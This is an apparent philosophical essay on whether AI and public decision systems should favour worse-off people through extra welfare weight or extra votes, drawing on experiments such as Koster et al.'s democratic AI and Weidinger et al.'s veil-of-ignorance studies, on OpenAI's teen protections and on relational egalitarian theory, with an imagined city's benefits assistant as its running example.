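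Each rule had a drawback when people played the game. With equal shares, contributions fell over time because players could benefit from what others gave without giving much themselves. Payment in proportion to coins contributed encouraged giving but left large inequalities. Under the third rule, poorer players quickly learned to give more, but the richest player, who gets back only half of his coins in the example, did not.

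To find a better rule, the researchers trained neural networks to imitate how people had played earlier games, then trained the AI to win as many of these simulated players' votes as possible. A simulated player tended to vote for the rule that paid it more relative to its starting coins, since this had best predicted real votes in pilot games. One more coin for a player who started with 2 therefore affected that player's vote as much as five more coins affected the vote of the player who started with 10. This made the AI's goal favour poorer players, but the researchers based it on how people vote rather than on a social welfare function.

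The AI's rule resembled the third one in the table, so it compensated players who started with less, at the richest player's expense. But players who gave less than about half of their coins got almost nothing back. New human players tried the AI's rule and one of the others for ten rounds each, then voted. The AI's rule won 513 of 776 votes (66.2 per cent) against equal shares, 450 of 740 (60.8 per cent) against payment in proportion to coins, and 951 of 1,744 (54.5 per cent) against the third rule. (These votes add up to 3,260, although the article gives 2,508 participants for this experiment.) In the most unequal groups, it got 47.4 per cent of the vote against the third rule, but the difference between the two rules was not reliable.

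The researchers also compared the AI with human referees, 61 former players whom they trained to set the payouts and paid £2 for each vote they won. Of 244 new players, 62.4 per cent preferred the AI's rule. The referees had given poorer players too little credit for contributing a large share of the little they had.

In every unequal group the poorer players had three of the four votes, so these results do not show that equal voters will favour a badly off minority. But the poorer players did not simply vote for whatever took most from the richest player. The researchers trained a second AI on simulated players who maximised their own returns, and in unequal groups it paid the fund mainly to the three poorer players. The richest player soon stopped contributing, which left less for everyone. The first AI's rule beat the second's with 57.2 per cent of 736 votes.

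In Ana's city, the comfortable residents are the majority, so an AI trained to win self-interested votes would learn to recommend Y. Koster and colleagues acknowledge that their method could favour a majority over a minority, and suggest adding protections to the AI's goal, much as the law protects minorities. The AI's rule also differs from prioritarianism because a poor player who keeps both her coins gets almost nothing from the fund, however little she has.

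Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) did not use voting in *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*. Their AI distributed a common pool of resources among four players, who could return some of what they received so that the pool grew again. The researchers trained it only to maximise the total that players took home. In an experiment with 640 people, this total was about 150 per cent higher than under the best of three simple rules, which gave players resources in proportion to what they had last returned. The result was also more equal, with a Gini coefficient (a measure of inequality that is zero when everyone has the same) of just over 0.2, compared with just under 0.4 under the proportional rule. That rule excluded players who returned nothing, often permanently. The AI also excluded players, but usually only briefly, so more of them could keep adding to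 the pool. A policy can therefore benefit people who have fallen behind even if its designer cares only about the total.

### Choosing without knowing one's position

If Ana, Ben and Cal vote on the rule out of self-interest, Ben and Cal choose the plain sum, and the city automates. They might vote differently if they had to choose before learning which of them would have the complicated claim. Rawls called this lack of knowledge a *veil of ignorance* and predicted that people behind it would give priority to the worst off. The economist John Harsanyi predicted that they would maximise the total. In the city's case, a person with an equal chance of being any of the three residents can expect 48 points on average under X and about 54.3 under Y. Someone interested only in that average picks Y, and someone who wants above all to avoid ending up with 1 point picks X.

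Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, ran five online studies with 2,508 participants in Britain. Each participant joined a group of four that harvested trees for a bonus. The other three members were computer players, though in most of the studies participants were told these were people. Some fields had many trees and others few. Each participant chose a principle for an AI assistant to follow, either helping the most disadvantaged players or collecting as many trees as possible, mainly in the dense fields. Half of the participants chose before learning which field they had, and half chose after.

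In the first study, the odds of choosing to help the disadvantaged were 9.3 times as high behind the veil as without it. In the next three, they were 2.6, 2.2 and 4.5 times as high. *How can we build human values into AI?* (Gabriel and McKee, 2023), a summary of the research, includes a chart showing that almost three quarters of people behind the veil made this choice. That is odds of about 3 to 1, and dividing them by 9.3 gives a share of about 24 per cent without the veil. The conversion is rough because the statistical analysis also took account of which field people had.

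The researchers then asked participants what they would choose if they played again in a different field. In the second study, some people who had chosen to help the disadvantaged, and had benefited from it, would lose out under the same principle in the new field. Of these, 66 per cent of those who had first chosen behind the veil kept their principle, compared with 30 per cent of those who had known their field. Choices to maximise the total were less stable, and only 29 per cent of people who had made that choice behind the veil kept to it when they stood to lose. The extra round was hypothetical, so participants lost nothing by being consistent.

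Weidinger and colleagues think the veil works mainly by making people consider fairness. In the first study, whether people mentioned fairness accounted for 51.2 per cent of the variation in choices behind the veil, and attitudes to risk for 6.5 per cent. But participants explained their choices only after making them, so some may have cited fairness to justify a choice they had made for other reasons. In the fourth study, participants knew that the others were computer players, and the veil still made them more likely to help the disadvantaged, although there was no other person to be fair to. In the fifth, the researchers replaced the descriptions of the two principles with the labels "Principle A" and "Principle B", and the veil had no statistically significant effect. The word "disadvantaged" may therefore have influenced people in the earlier studies, but the fifth study's analysis included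 only 196 people and could have missed a moderate effect.

The participants also had only two principles to choose from. In an older experiment by Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer, which *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)* (2026) describes, 34 groups of five students considered four:

- maximise the lowest income
- maximise average income
- maximise average income with a guaranteed minimum
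- maximise average income with a limit on inequality

If the city applied these principles to wellbeing, the first would select X and the second would select Y. The third would select X if the minimum was above 1 and no higher than 16. Weidinger and colleagues report that Frohlich's experiments found support for combining a minimum with maximisation, and suggest offering such principles in future studies. Some people who chose to help the most disadvantaged might have preferred a guaranteed minimum. *NormCoRe* repeats the experiment with AI agents instead of students. The results may reveal something about the agents, but they are not evidence of what voters would accept.

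Schokkaert and Tarroux (2021), in *Empirical research on ethical preferences*, reviewed surveys and paid experiments and concluded that a majority will not necessarily support prioritarian policies. Many participants reject the *Pigou–Dalton principle*, which every prioritarian sum implies. It says that moving some income or wellbeing from a better-off person to a worse-off one is an improvement if it narrows the gap between them. People also care about the source of income differences, so Ben might support priority for Ana if an illness made her poor but not if he thinks she avoided work. Schokkaert and Tarroux add that people choose differently behind a veil than as a *social planner* deciding for others, so the veil is not a neutral way to find out what people already think is fair.

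### Vulnerable users in OpenAI's rules

AI companies also write rules for people who need special protection. The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* lists preventing serious harm to users and others as one of the company's goals. OpenAI's *Updating Model Spec with teen protections* describes principles for users under 18. ChatGPT should take extra care with subjects such as self-harm, sexualised roleplay, dangerous substances and body image, and should neither condescend to teenagers nor treat them as adults. eWeek's *Under Pressure, OpenAI Expands Teen Safety Protections in ChatGPT* reports that teenagers' safety takes priority even when it may conflict with the chatbot's core functions.

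These principles protect a group of people from particular harms, which is different from giving priority to the worse off. A happy sixteen-year-old from a rich family gets the extra care, but Ana does not, because she is an adult. Taking care with one user also does not require comparing their gains and losses with those of other users. Teenagers do not get extra voice either, since the chatbot is not supposed to drop the precautions when they ask it to.

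OpenAI decided on the principles. The American Psychological Association reviewed an early draft, and eWeek reports that lawmakers and bereaved parents had pressured the company, which faced several lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to suicide and psychosis. These groups influenced the result through expertise, legal threats and publicity, but none of them had a vote. OpenAI writes in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that benefiting humanity is the company's own goal and not a direct instruction to the model. So even if OpenAI understood that goal in a prioritarian way, its models would not necessarily weigh people's wellbeing that way.

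Rawls's principles cover a society's main institutions, and it is unclear whether these include a company like OpenAI. *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles* notes that some philosophers include only legally coercive institutions, while others go by how profound an institution's effects are. The city's benefits office would probably qualify under either view, but a private chatbot company could qualify only under the second.

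### If equal voters reject priority

Suppose the residents vote on the rule, and the plain sum wins by two to one. The city can accept the result without reducing anyone's voice, and Ana can try to persuade Ben before the next ballot. If she fails, she bears the burden of Y, and she may lose again whenever Ben and Cal share an interest that conflicts with hers. Rawls would not have taken the vote as proof that the outcome was just because, as Estlund stresses, Rawls judged political procedures by the justice of their likely results.

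A lottery could give Ana a better chance without giving her more votes. In the game that Koster and colleagues designed in 2022, a rule's chance of being used in a group's final rounds was equal to its share of the votes. In the city, the same method would give the sum of square roots, and so X, a one in three chance. Each vote would affect the odds equally, but the city would sometimes adopt a rule that most residents had voted against.

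Rights can exclude some options from a vote. If every claimant has a right to have a person review her case, the city cannot adopt Y as it stands, whatever Ben and Cal want. Such a right protects Ana from a specific loss but gives her no priority on other questions. How much it reduces other people's say depends partly on who creates it. Residents who adopt it by an equal vote have agreed to limit themselves, whereas if judges or a company's staff write it, everyone else loses their say on that question. Entrenching the right also gives its supporters, rich or poor, extra voice on this issue. If 100 residents need a two-thirds majority to repeal it, 34 of them can keep it against the wishes of the other 66.

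The city could also ask residents to choose behind a veil of ignorance. Ben cannot forget that he is comfortable, so he would have to imagine that he might be anyone, or vote on rules for future systems before anyone knew whom they would affect. If the result is binding, residents lose the chance to vote using what they know about their own lives, including what Ana has learned from dealing with the benefits office. The people who run the exercise gain influence, because they choose which principles to offer and how to describe them. Weidinger and colleagues' fifth study suggests that the descriptions can matter a great deal.

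If the result is only advisory, everyone keeps an equal and informed vote. Laura Weidinger and Iason Gabriel seem to prefer something like this. In an interview for Nautilus' *Who Should Make the Rules That Govern AI?* (2023), they said that everyone affected by AI should have a say over its principles, and that experiments like theirs cannot replace democratically legitimate ways of choosing them. But with an advisory result, the comfortable majority could return to the plain sum once it knew its position. If three quarters of comfortable residents chose priority behind the veil, and 66 per cent of those kept to it afterwards, about half would still support it. The 66 per cent figure comes from a game with a maximum harvesting bonus of £1.50, and people may be less likely to keep to a principle that lowers their wellbeing by 17 points.

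## What each does to people's standing as equals

People have *equal standing* when none of them ranks above another in the community that decides. A decision can turn out well for Ana and still treat her or Ben as ranking below the others. Extra welfare weight and extra voice both favour Ana, so the city needs a defence of either one that both Ben and Ana can accept without thinking of themselves as lesser members of the community.

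### Equal concern and equal respect

In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), Dworkin argued that governments owe the people they govern equal concern, because people can suffer, and equal respect, because they can form their own ideas about how to live and act on them. There is some reason to see extra welfare weight as expressing concern for how Ana's life goes, and a vote as expressing respect for her judgment. A city that works from Ana's figures, 16 and 1, attends to her life without needing her opinions. To count her ballot, it needs her opinion but not the figures.

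But equal concern does not settle how much weight each person's gains and losses should get. Ben may ask how the city's concern can be equal if each point Ana loses counts 3.4 times as much as each point he gains. A prioritarian can answer that the same function applies to everyone, and that Ben's points would get the extra weight if he were at 16. A utilitarian can also claim equal concern, because she counts every point the same. Equal concern rules out discounting Ben's points just because they are his, but neither the sum of square roots nor the plain sum does that.

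The link between respect and voting is weaker still. Having one's own ideas about how to live is different from having a share in decisions about how everyone else lives, and Dworkin did not think equal respect required equal political power. According to Man-kong Li in *Why Egalitarian Distributive Justice Needs Equal Suffrage*, Dworkin held in *Sovereign Virtue* (2000) that if everyone has a just share of resources, they can lead their own lives, and the government has already respected them as equals.

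Dworkin distinguished political *impact*, which a person has through her own vote, from *influence*, which includes her ability to persuade others. Equal impact still leaves rich people with greater influence. Equalising influence would mean stopping some people from spending their fair shares on politics while others spent theirs as they liked. He supported equal votes mainly because history has made them a symbol of equal standing. Where that symbol was in place, he was willing to have electoral districts drawn so that votes in poorer areas had more impact. He might therefore have let the city give votes in Ana's neighbourhood slightly more weight.

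### The argument that extra voice breaks equal standing

*Relational egalitarians* hold that justice is largely about whether people relate to one another as equals. Two of the best known, Elizabeth Anderson and Niko Kolodny, insist on equal votes. Bengtson (2020), in *Differential Voting Weights and Relational Egalitarianism*, quotes Kolodny's principle that "if a procedure gives anyone a say, it should give everyone an equal say". The argument behind it has roughly these steps:

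1. People have equal standing only if none of them is another's superior.
2. If two people must both obey a decision and cannot avoid it, the one with more power over it is to that extent the other's superior.
3. Political decisions are of this kind. Kolodny points out that people usually cannot escape them at will, that the state threatens force against anyone who disobeys, and that no higher authority can overrule them.
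4. Someone with extra votes has more power over political decisions than someone with one vote.
5. So extra votes make the person who holds them the superior of everyone else.

Extra welfare weight avoids this conclusion because the fourth step does not apply to it. Ana cannot use the weight on her wellbeing to make Ben do anything. She cannot withhold it, trade it or apply it to the parking permits, and it shrinks if her life improves.

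However, somebody has to choose the function and fill in the figures. An official who does this alone has the kind of power over both Ana and Ben that the second step describes. Kolodny's principle is conditional, so the city could satisfy it by tossing a coin, since nobody has a say in how a coin lands. A formula is different because a person designed it. Extra welfare weight therefore leaves the residents equal to one another, but it leaves them equal to the official only if the official answers to voters who have an equal say.

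The second step also needs support, because a single vote is worth so little. Li tries to support it by asking what explains the symbolism that Dworkin accepted. If the symbol has no moral force, the Chartists and other movements for equal votes were fighting for a mere convention, which is hard to believe. If it does have moral force, something must explain that force. Custom is reason enough to wear black at a funeral, because another colour would do as well. But a voting system shapes laws that the state enforces, so citizens can ask for a better reason. Li thinks the most plausible one is that people have equal moral standing.

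Li borrows from the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron the idea that citizens are thinking agents who can deliberate about morality and see things from other people's point of view. Some people do this better than others, but differences above a threshold do not matter, just as everyone over the voting age can vote, however old they are. Li answers the objection that one vote changes nothing by saying that people vote as members of large groups, whose votes together do change things.

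The philosopher Steven Wall has argued that unequal votes could express equal regard if they reliably led to more egalitarian results. Li answers that people want to bring about good results themselves, not merely to have them happen. He compares a political community to a group of friends, where someone whose voice always counts for less when the group makes plans will eventually stop thinking of herself as a full member.

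The comparison is strongest against Mill's scheme, in which Ana would have less say than Ben on every subject for as long as she remained less educated. It also has some force against giving Ana three fixed votes, because then Ben is the friend who counts for less. But in Li's example both the neglected friend's interests and her voice count for less, and Ben, whose life is comfortable, is unlikely to feel like an outsider. Li allows that other goals may outweigh strict equality between votes. He shares Dworkin's wish to counter the influence of rich people, but would do it by giving everyone access to the media, limiting campaign spending or funding parties publicly.

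### Would equal votes make Ana an equal?

In *One person, one vote and the importance of baseline*, Bengtson separates three claims relational egalitarians make in favor of equal votes and tests each against his example of a community where only the worst-off person has a second vote.

The causal claim is that unequal votes lead people to treat one another as superiors and inferiors. Bengtson replies that equal votes can have the same effect. He imagines a white majority that always votes together, so that the Black minority gets its way only when white voters agree. Both groups may come to see the minority as inferior. Ana is in a similar position if she loses two to one on benefits, then housing, then buses. Equal votes therefore do not guarantee equal relations, but whether extra votes would improve relations is an empirical question, and they might make Ben's neighbours resentful.

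The expressive claim is that unequal votes send the message that some people matter less. Bengtson accepts that practices can send messages nobody intended. In an example from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, the hosts of a street party invite every family except the only Black one. The family may reasonably take offence even if the hosts forgot them or invited only people with children. But the message depends on the setting. In a city whose officials have lost claimants' forms for years, claimants who are repeatedly outvoted may take this as a sign that nobody cares about them, and may see an extra vote as a sign that somebody does.

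An extra vote can also send an unwelcome message to the person who receives it. In *What Is the Point of Equality?* (1999), Anderson imagined a government agency writing to disabled people to explain that it was compensating them for their inferior lives. A list of residents with extra votes would be a little like those letters, particularly if neighbours could read it. Brighouse and Fleurbaey worry similarly about weighting votes by moral competence, because a publicly low rating would seriously hurt most people. Extra welfare weight does not always need such a list. The Green Book's weights rest on the average incomes of groups, so an analyst can apply them to a bus scheme without learning any passenger's name. But an official who must put a figure on Ana's life is again judging her personally.

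The constitutive claim is that having equal votes is part of what it means to be equals, whatever the votes cause or express. Bengtson objects that this assumes what it is supposed to prove. He adds that many unequal relationships, such as those between teachers and students or doctors and patients, are not unjust, so relational egalitarians must explain which ones are. An inequality that raises the person with the lowest standing seems unlikely to be one of them. Finally, he describes a scheme that gives everyone more votes at some ages than at others, so that votes are unequal on any given day but equal over whole lives. Even David Peña-Rangel, who defends the constitutive claim, admits that such a scheme could be compatible with equality in exceptional cases.

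The age scheme shows that equal standing does not require equal votes at every moment, but it helps Ana's case less, because everyone grows older, whereas Ben will probably never become the worst-off person in the city and get the second vote. The comparison with teachers and doctors is also imperfect. A patient can usually find another doctor, and a doctor's authority covers only medical matters, whereas Kolodny's argument concerns decisions that people cannot escape.

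### Power outside the polling booth

Guerrero argues that his scheme insults nobody. Elections already give representatives far more power than other people, and few voters take this to mean that they are inferior. He concludes that the real insult is suggesting that some people deserve power more than others because of who they are. His scheme does not imply this, because it gives weaker votes to people who already have more power, and anyone whose power falls gets a stronger vote.

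Prioritarians defend extra welfare weight in the same way. Their function treats Ben as it would treat anyone at his level of wellbeing, and Guerrero's schedule treats him as it would treat anyone with his power score. If extra voice is worse for equal standing, it must be because Ana decides how to use her votes, including on questions that do not affect her.

Guerrero also uses the argument from hierarchy to support the opposite conclusion. Powerful people can use their influence to get laws that suit them and keep others dependent and easy to exploit. An election with equal votes may then hide the hierarchy and make it look legitimate. Kolodny's own definition of democracy is compatible with this point, because it can include equal opportunity for informal as well as formal influence. If informal power counts, Ben may already be Ana's superior even when each has one vote.

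How far the reply succeeds depends on the size of the correction. If Ana's extra votes exactly cancel Ben's contacts and money, neither is above the other, but if they do more than that, she has power over him. The correction could easily be too large in Guerrero's example, where the least powerful 30 per cent of voters can defeat everyone else, and nobody has a reliable way to measure how many votes would offset a person's informal power.

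It is also hard to decide what should count as power. Li cites the political theorist Charles Beitz's point that votes act directly on a decision, while money and status act by changing voters' minds. Brighouse and Fleurbaey accept unequal influence that comes from political skill or from giving reasons, provided that other voters accept the reasons after thinking about them, but they want to prevent or offset influence that comes from charisma, reputation, manipulation, threats, bribes or organised numbers. A detailed power score would reduce the voting weight of both a well-known nurse who persuades people with good evidence about hospitals and a businessman who threatens to close a factory. Guerrero acknowledges that influence through good arguments may be acceptable, but sets the problem aside because present societies are so far from having only that kind of influence.

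### Respect for people with more at stake

Brighouse and Fleurbaey think equal votes can be disrespectful. If people who hardly care about a decision outvote people whose lives depend on it, the second group has to submit to the will of the first. Suppose a whole country voted on the opening hours of one village's library. Everyone would have an equal say, but the villagers would have almost no influence over their own library. Brighouse and Fleurbaey would call this equal respect at a low level, and they think everyone gets more respect if each village decides for itself.

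They extend the idea to individual rights. Where Ana lives and what she believes matter mainly to her, so she should have all the power over them. If everyone in the city had an equal vote on her religion, she would lose that power, and the equality of the votes would not make up for it.

They agree with Kolodny on one vote each in general elections, because they think citizens have similar stakes there. The dispute is about decisions such as the choice between X and Y, where stakes differ sharply. If the person with more at stake changes from one decision to the next, Ana has the heavier vote on benefits and Ben has it on the noise from the road outside his house, and neither is clearly the other's superior. But if Ana depends on the city for nearly everything, she will have the heavier vote nearly every time. Ben's position is then close to what it would be if she had fixed extra votes,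 except that he loses influence only on questions that matter less to him than to her.

Bengtson argues that people whose votes carry different weight because their stakes differ can still be equals in several respects, including moral and epistemic standing. If the city gives Ana a heavier vote because she has more to lose, it implies nothing about who is wiser. But if it does so because claimants understand the benefits office better, it ranks her above Ben as a source of knowledge, though only on that subject.

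### The autonomy objection

For the theorem that links votes to a prioritarian sum to apply, someone must choose the function f before the vote. If the residents all vote for their own interests, X wins with square-root weights and Y wins with plain differences in wellbeing, so whoever chooses f in effect chooses between X and Y.

Angell and Huseby object that this takes the decision away from the residents. People disagree about what justice requires, and Angell and Huseby think the democratic response is to settle the matter together. Weights based on one theory of justice settle it without a vote on the theory. This wrongs even the residents who agree with the theory, because they had no part in adopting it. A defender could limit the scheme to communities where everyone accepts the same theory, but Angell and Huseby reply that such communities would have little left to vote about.

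Any voting rule, including equal votes, depends on some view about fairness that nobody has yet voted on, because a community cannot vote on how to vote without already having a method. Angell and Huseby's criterion requires an account of people's interests, and they assume that it would exclude offensive ones, such as an interest in harming others. Somebody would have to decide which interests are offensive. But equal votes depend on a prior view of fairness less than prioritarian weights do. With equal votes, Ben can argue for the plain sum and Ana for square roots, and neither theory gives its supporter an advantage at the start. With prioritarian weights, the voting rule already includes part of what the prioritarian side is arguing for.

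The objection applies at least as strongly to extra welfare weight when an official imposes it, because the official also chooses f and nobody votes. Angell and Huseby do not oppose correcting injustice, but they want people to decide together which principles of distribution to follow. An equal vote on the rule would therefore meet their objection, whichever rule won.

### Who defines a person's good?

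Ana could have reason to complain even if the city gave her wellbeing a lot of weight, because she might have no part in making the policies that benefit her. Officials might read her file, estimate how she was doing and choose what was best for her without ever asking her anything.

Disabled people have often made this complaint. The disability rights movement's slogan is "Nothing about us without us", and the United Nations' 2006 convention on the rights of disabled people requires governments to involve disabled people closely in decisions that concern them. The movement was reacting to a long history of doctors, charities and relatives deciding, often with good intentions, where disabled people should live and what they needed. Brighouse and Fleurbaey share part of this concern. They suspect modern societies are too paternalistic towards people with cognitive disabilities who can still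 understand and pursue their own interests, and they think such people should have most or all of the usual rights of citizenship.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey's scheme requires that everyone's interests count in proportion to their stakes and that people represent themselves whenever possible. A good official with an accurate welfare function could meet the first requirement, but meeting the second requires people to take part in the decision.

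An outsider may also fail to believe or understand the person whose life he is measuring. In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), the philosopher Miranda Fricker described two ways people can be wronged as knowers. *Testimonial injustice* occurs when prejudice makes a listener give someone's word too little credit. A caseworker who assumes that claimants exaggerate, for instance, might ignore Ana's report that the software misread her earnings. *Hermeneutical injustice* occurs when a society lacks the concepts a group needs to make sense of its experience. Before the term "sexual harassment" existed, women found it harder to explain what was happening to them at work. A complaints form with boxes for "delay" and "error" may have the same effect on a small scale if Ana's difficulty is that she can't find out what the office thinks she has done.

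Guerrero adds the philosopher Charles Mills's idea of *white ignorance*, meaning systematic errors about race and history that a society encourages in its more powerful members. Such errors would not cancel out if the city asked more officials.

A vote protects Ana well against testimonial injustice, because the clerk who counts her ballot does not have to believe her. It does little about hermeneutical injustice, because a ballot that offers X and Y, like the complaints form, gives her no way to describe her real difficulty. Giving her three such ballots instead of one does not change this.

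Defenders of extra welfare weight can reply that the city should measure wellbeing by people's own values. As Brighouse and Fleurbaey point out, many theories of justice already hold that a person's interests depend substantially on what she considers important. Suppose Ana's illness worsens, and the city can pay for a care home or for support in her own flat. An official rates each option for health and independence and thinks health matters three times as much as independence, but Ana thinks they matter equally.

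| | Health | Independence | Average, official's priorities | Average, Ana's priorities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care home | 30 | 10 | 25 | 20 |
| Support in her flat | 20 | 25 | 21.25 | 22.5 |

By the official's priorities, the care home is better for Ana by 3.75 points. If the city counts each of her points three times, that lead grows to 11.25, so the extra weight gives the city more reason to do something she doesn't want. By her own priorities, her flat is better by 2.5 points, and the extra weight helps her get it.

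This reply answers much of the complaint about paternalism. But it depends on the city listening to Ana and giving her word enough credit, so testimonial injustice remains a danger. It also limits what she can contribute. She can tell the official that independence matters to her, but if she thinks the city should keep human staff for the sake of people she has never met, that opinion does not belong in a measure of her own wellbeing.

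The disability movement's demand for participation is not a demand for extra votes, either. The United Nations convention protects disabled people's right to vote on an equal basis with others, and its duty to consult applies mainly before a vote, when governments design the options. Involving Ana at that stage might help her more than two extra votes would, because she could propose something better than X or Y.

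### Standing when a company decides

Bengtson contrasts a monarchy with a democracy in which someone has one extra vote. Most AI systems are closer to the monarchy, because a company chooses the raters, the training method and the weights.

*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) argues that, with a few exceptions, current methods of training AI to follow human values allow no meaningful public participation and are not publicly accountable. It contrasts this with lawmaking, where members of the public can comment on proposed regulations and serve on juries. Annotators do have some unplanned power. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) finds that they rank principles in different orders when the principles conflict, and warns that the field has no safeguards like those that limit judges' discretion.

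Suppose 1,000 people rate an assistant that a million people use, and 50 of the raters are benefit claimants. If the developer counts each claimant's ratings three times, the claimants' share of the total weight rises from 5 per cent to about 14 per cent. Ana is a claimant but not a rater, so she still has no voice. Other claimants, whom she did not choose and cannot replace, gain influence over a system she has to use. Ben probably isn't a rater either. The multiplier can hardly make Ana his superior when neither of them has any say and the developer can change it at any time. The inequality that matters most for their standing is between them and the developer.

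Its importance depends on whether people can avoid the system. Ben can stop using a commercial chatbot, the company cannot send the police after him, and courts and legislatures can overrule it, so Kolodny's three features are mostly absent. Ana, however, cannot take her claim to another benefits office, and the assistant's decisions carry the city's authority. Brighouse and Fleurbaey add that when a decision must account for complicated needs, leaving is a poor substitute for speaking because it conveys less information. If Ben leaves, the developer learns that he was unhappy but not why.

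Gabriel and Keeling (2025), in *A Matter of Principle?*, start from what developers owe to people in this position. They argue that two common goals for AI, following human intentions and being "helpful, honest and harmless", give too little guidance when a system serves several parties in many settings. The benefits assistant, for example, cannot follow everyone's intentions if Ana wants a caseworker and Ben wants speed. Their deeper objection is that both goals have the wrong kind of justification, because an AI system needs to be justified to the people it affects, who hold different beliefs about what is valuable. They propose that developers align AI with principles produced by fair processes.

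The word "claims" in their subtitle, *AI alignment as the Fair Treatment of Claims*, suggests a way to combine concern with respect. Ana's claim is stronger if she has more to lose, which is a fact about her wellbeing. But a claim is also something she can make and other people have to answer. In an earlier article published by the American Academy of Arts & Sciences, Gabriel made both demands of AI systems that form part of a society's main institutions. They must meet a standard of public justification and promote fair outcomes, with particular attention to the worst off.

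Neither demand fixes how much more a strong claim should count. *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, a talk on the same problem, argues for adding randomness to algorithmic decisions. It draws on the philosopher John Broome's theory, which it summarises as respecting claims in proportion to their strength. A lottery on these lines would give X a 60 per cent chance if the city measured claims by square-root stakes, but about 31 per cent if it measured them by plain differences in wellbeing. The lottery gives every claim some chance, but people still have to agree on how to measure claims, and Angell and Huseby's objection applies to that choice as well.

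Fair processes may need experts as well as votes. *New AISoLA contribution on Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, a summary of a paper by the research centre CERTAIN, distinguishes justifying democratic procedures by their results from justifying them by their legitimacy. The paper concludes that both justifications are harder to make than people usually assume, and recommends combining expert judgment, public participation and institutional safeguards.

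### What an affected person could contest

Someone who loses a decision can more easily see herself as an equal if she can challenge how it was made. Extra welfare weight and extra voice give her different things to challenge.

| | Extra welfare weight | Extra voice |
|---|---|---|
| Facts about people | Wellbeing figures | Who qualifies for extra votes |
| Strength of the favour | The function and its zero point | The number of votes and the decisions they cover |
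| The result | The calculation | The count |
| Reasons for the result | The city has to give them | Voters do not have to give any |

A city that uses extra welfare weight has to give reasons that people can test. If Ana shows that her level under X should be 25 and not 16, the sum of square roots for X rises from 20 to 21. Ben can argue that the square root favours her too much, and the city has to defend it. If the city relies on votes instead, Ana can demand a recount, but she cannot appeal on the grounds that Cal voted without reading the leaflet. In one sense she has less need to appeal, since she took part in the decision.

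Challenges to extra voice can also be more personal. Ben can contest Ana's additional votes most directly by arguing that she is not badly off enough to have them. A public hearing on that question would harm her by exposing her finances and health to her neighbours. The city could hold the hearing in private, but Ben would then have to trust a decision he could not inspect. Welfare weights based on individual wellbeing figures raise the same problem, while weights for broad income groups mostly avoid it.

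People assessed by an AI system may not know that they have anything to contest. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) argues that organisations should disclose the criteria behind a decision as far as possible. People whom an algorithm treats unfairly should be able to learn why, complain, have the mistake corrected and, if necessary, receive compensation. These rights would help Ana if the assistant wrongly rejected her claim, because an appeals officer could read her file, find the missing earnings record and pay her.

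They would help less if her complaint concerned the weights. Suppose the developer trained the assistant with MaxMin-RLHF, and the least satisfied group turned out to be wealthy residents who found its replies too plain. To object, Ana would need to know how the algorithm sorted the raters into groups, how satisfied each group was, and which group the training favoured at each stage. A successful appeal about her own claim would change none of these. The developer would have to change the weights and retrain the model. The city could secure a right to demand this in its contract with the developer, and Ana could then use that right without having rated an answer.
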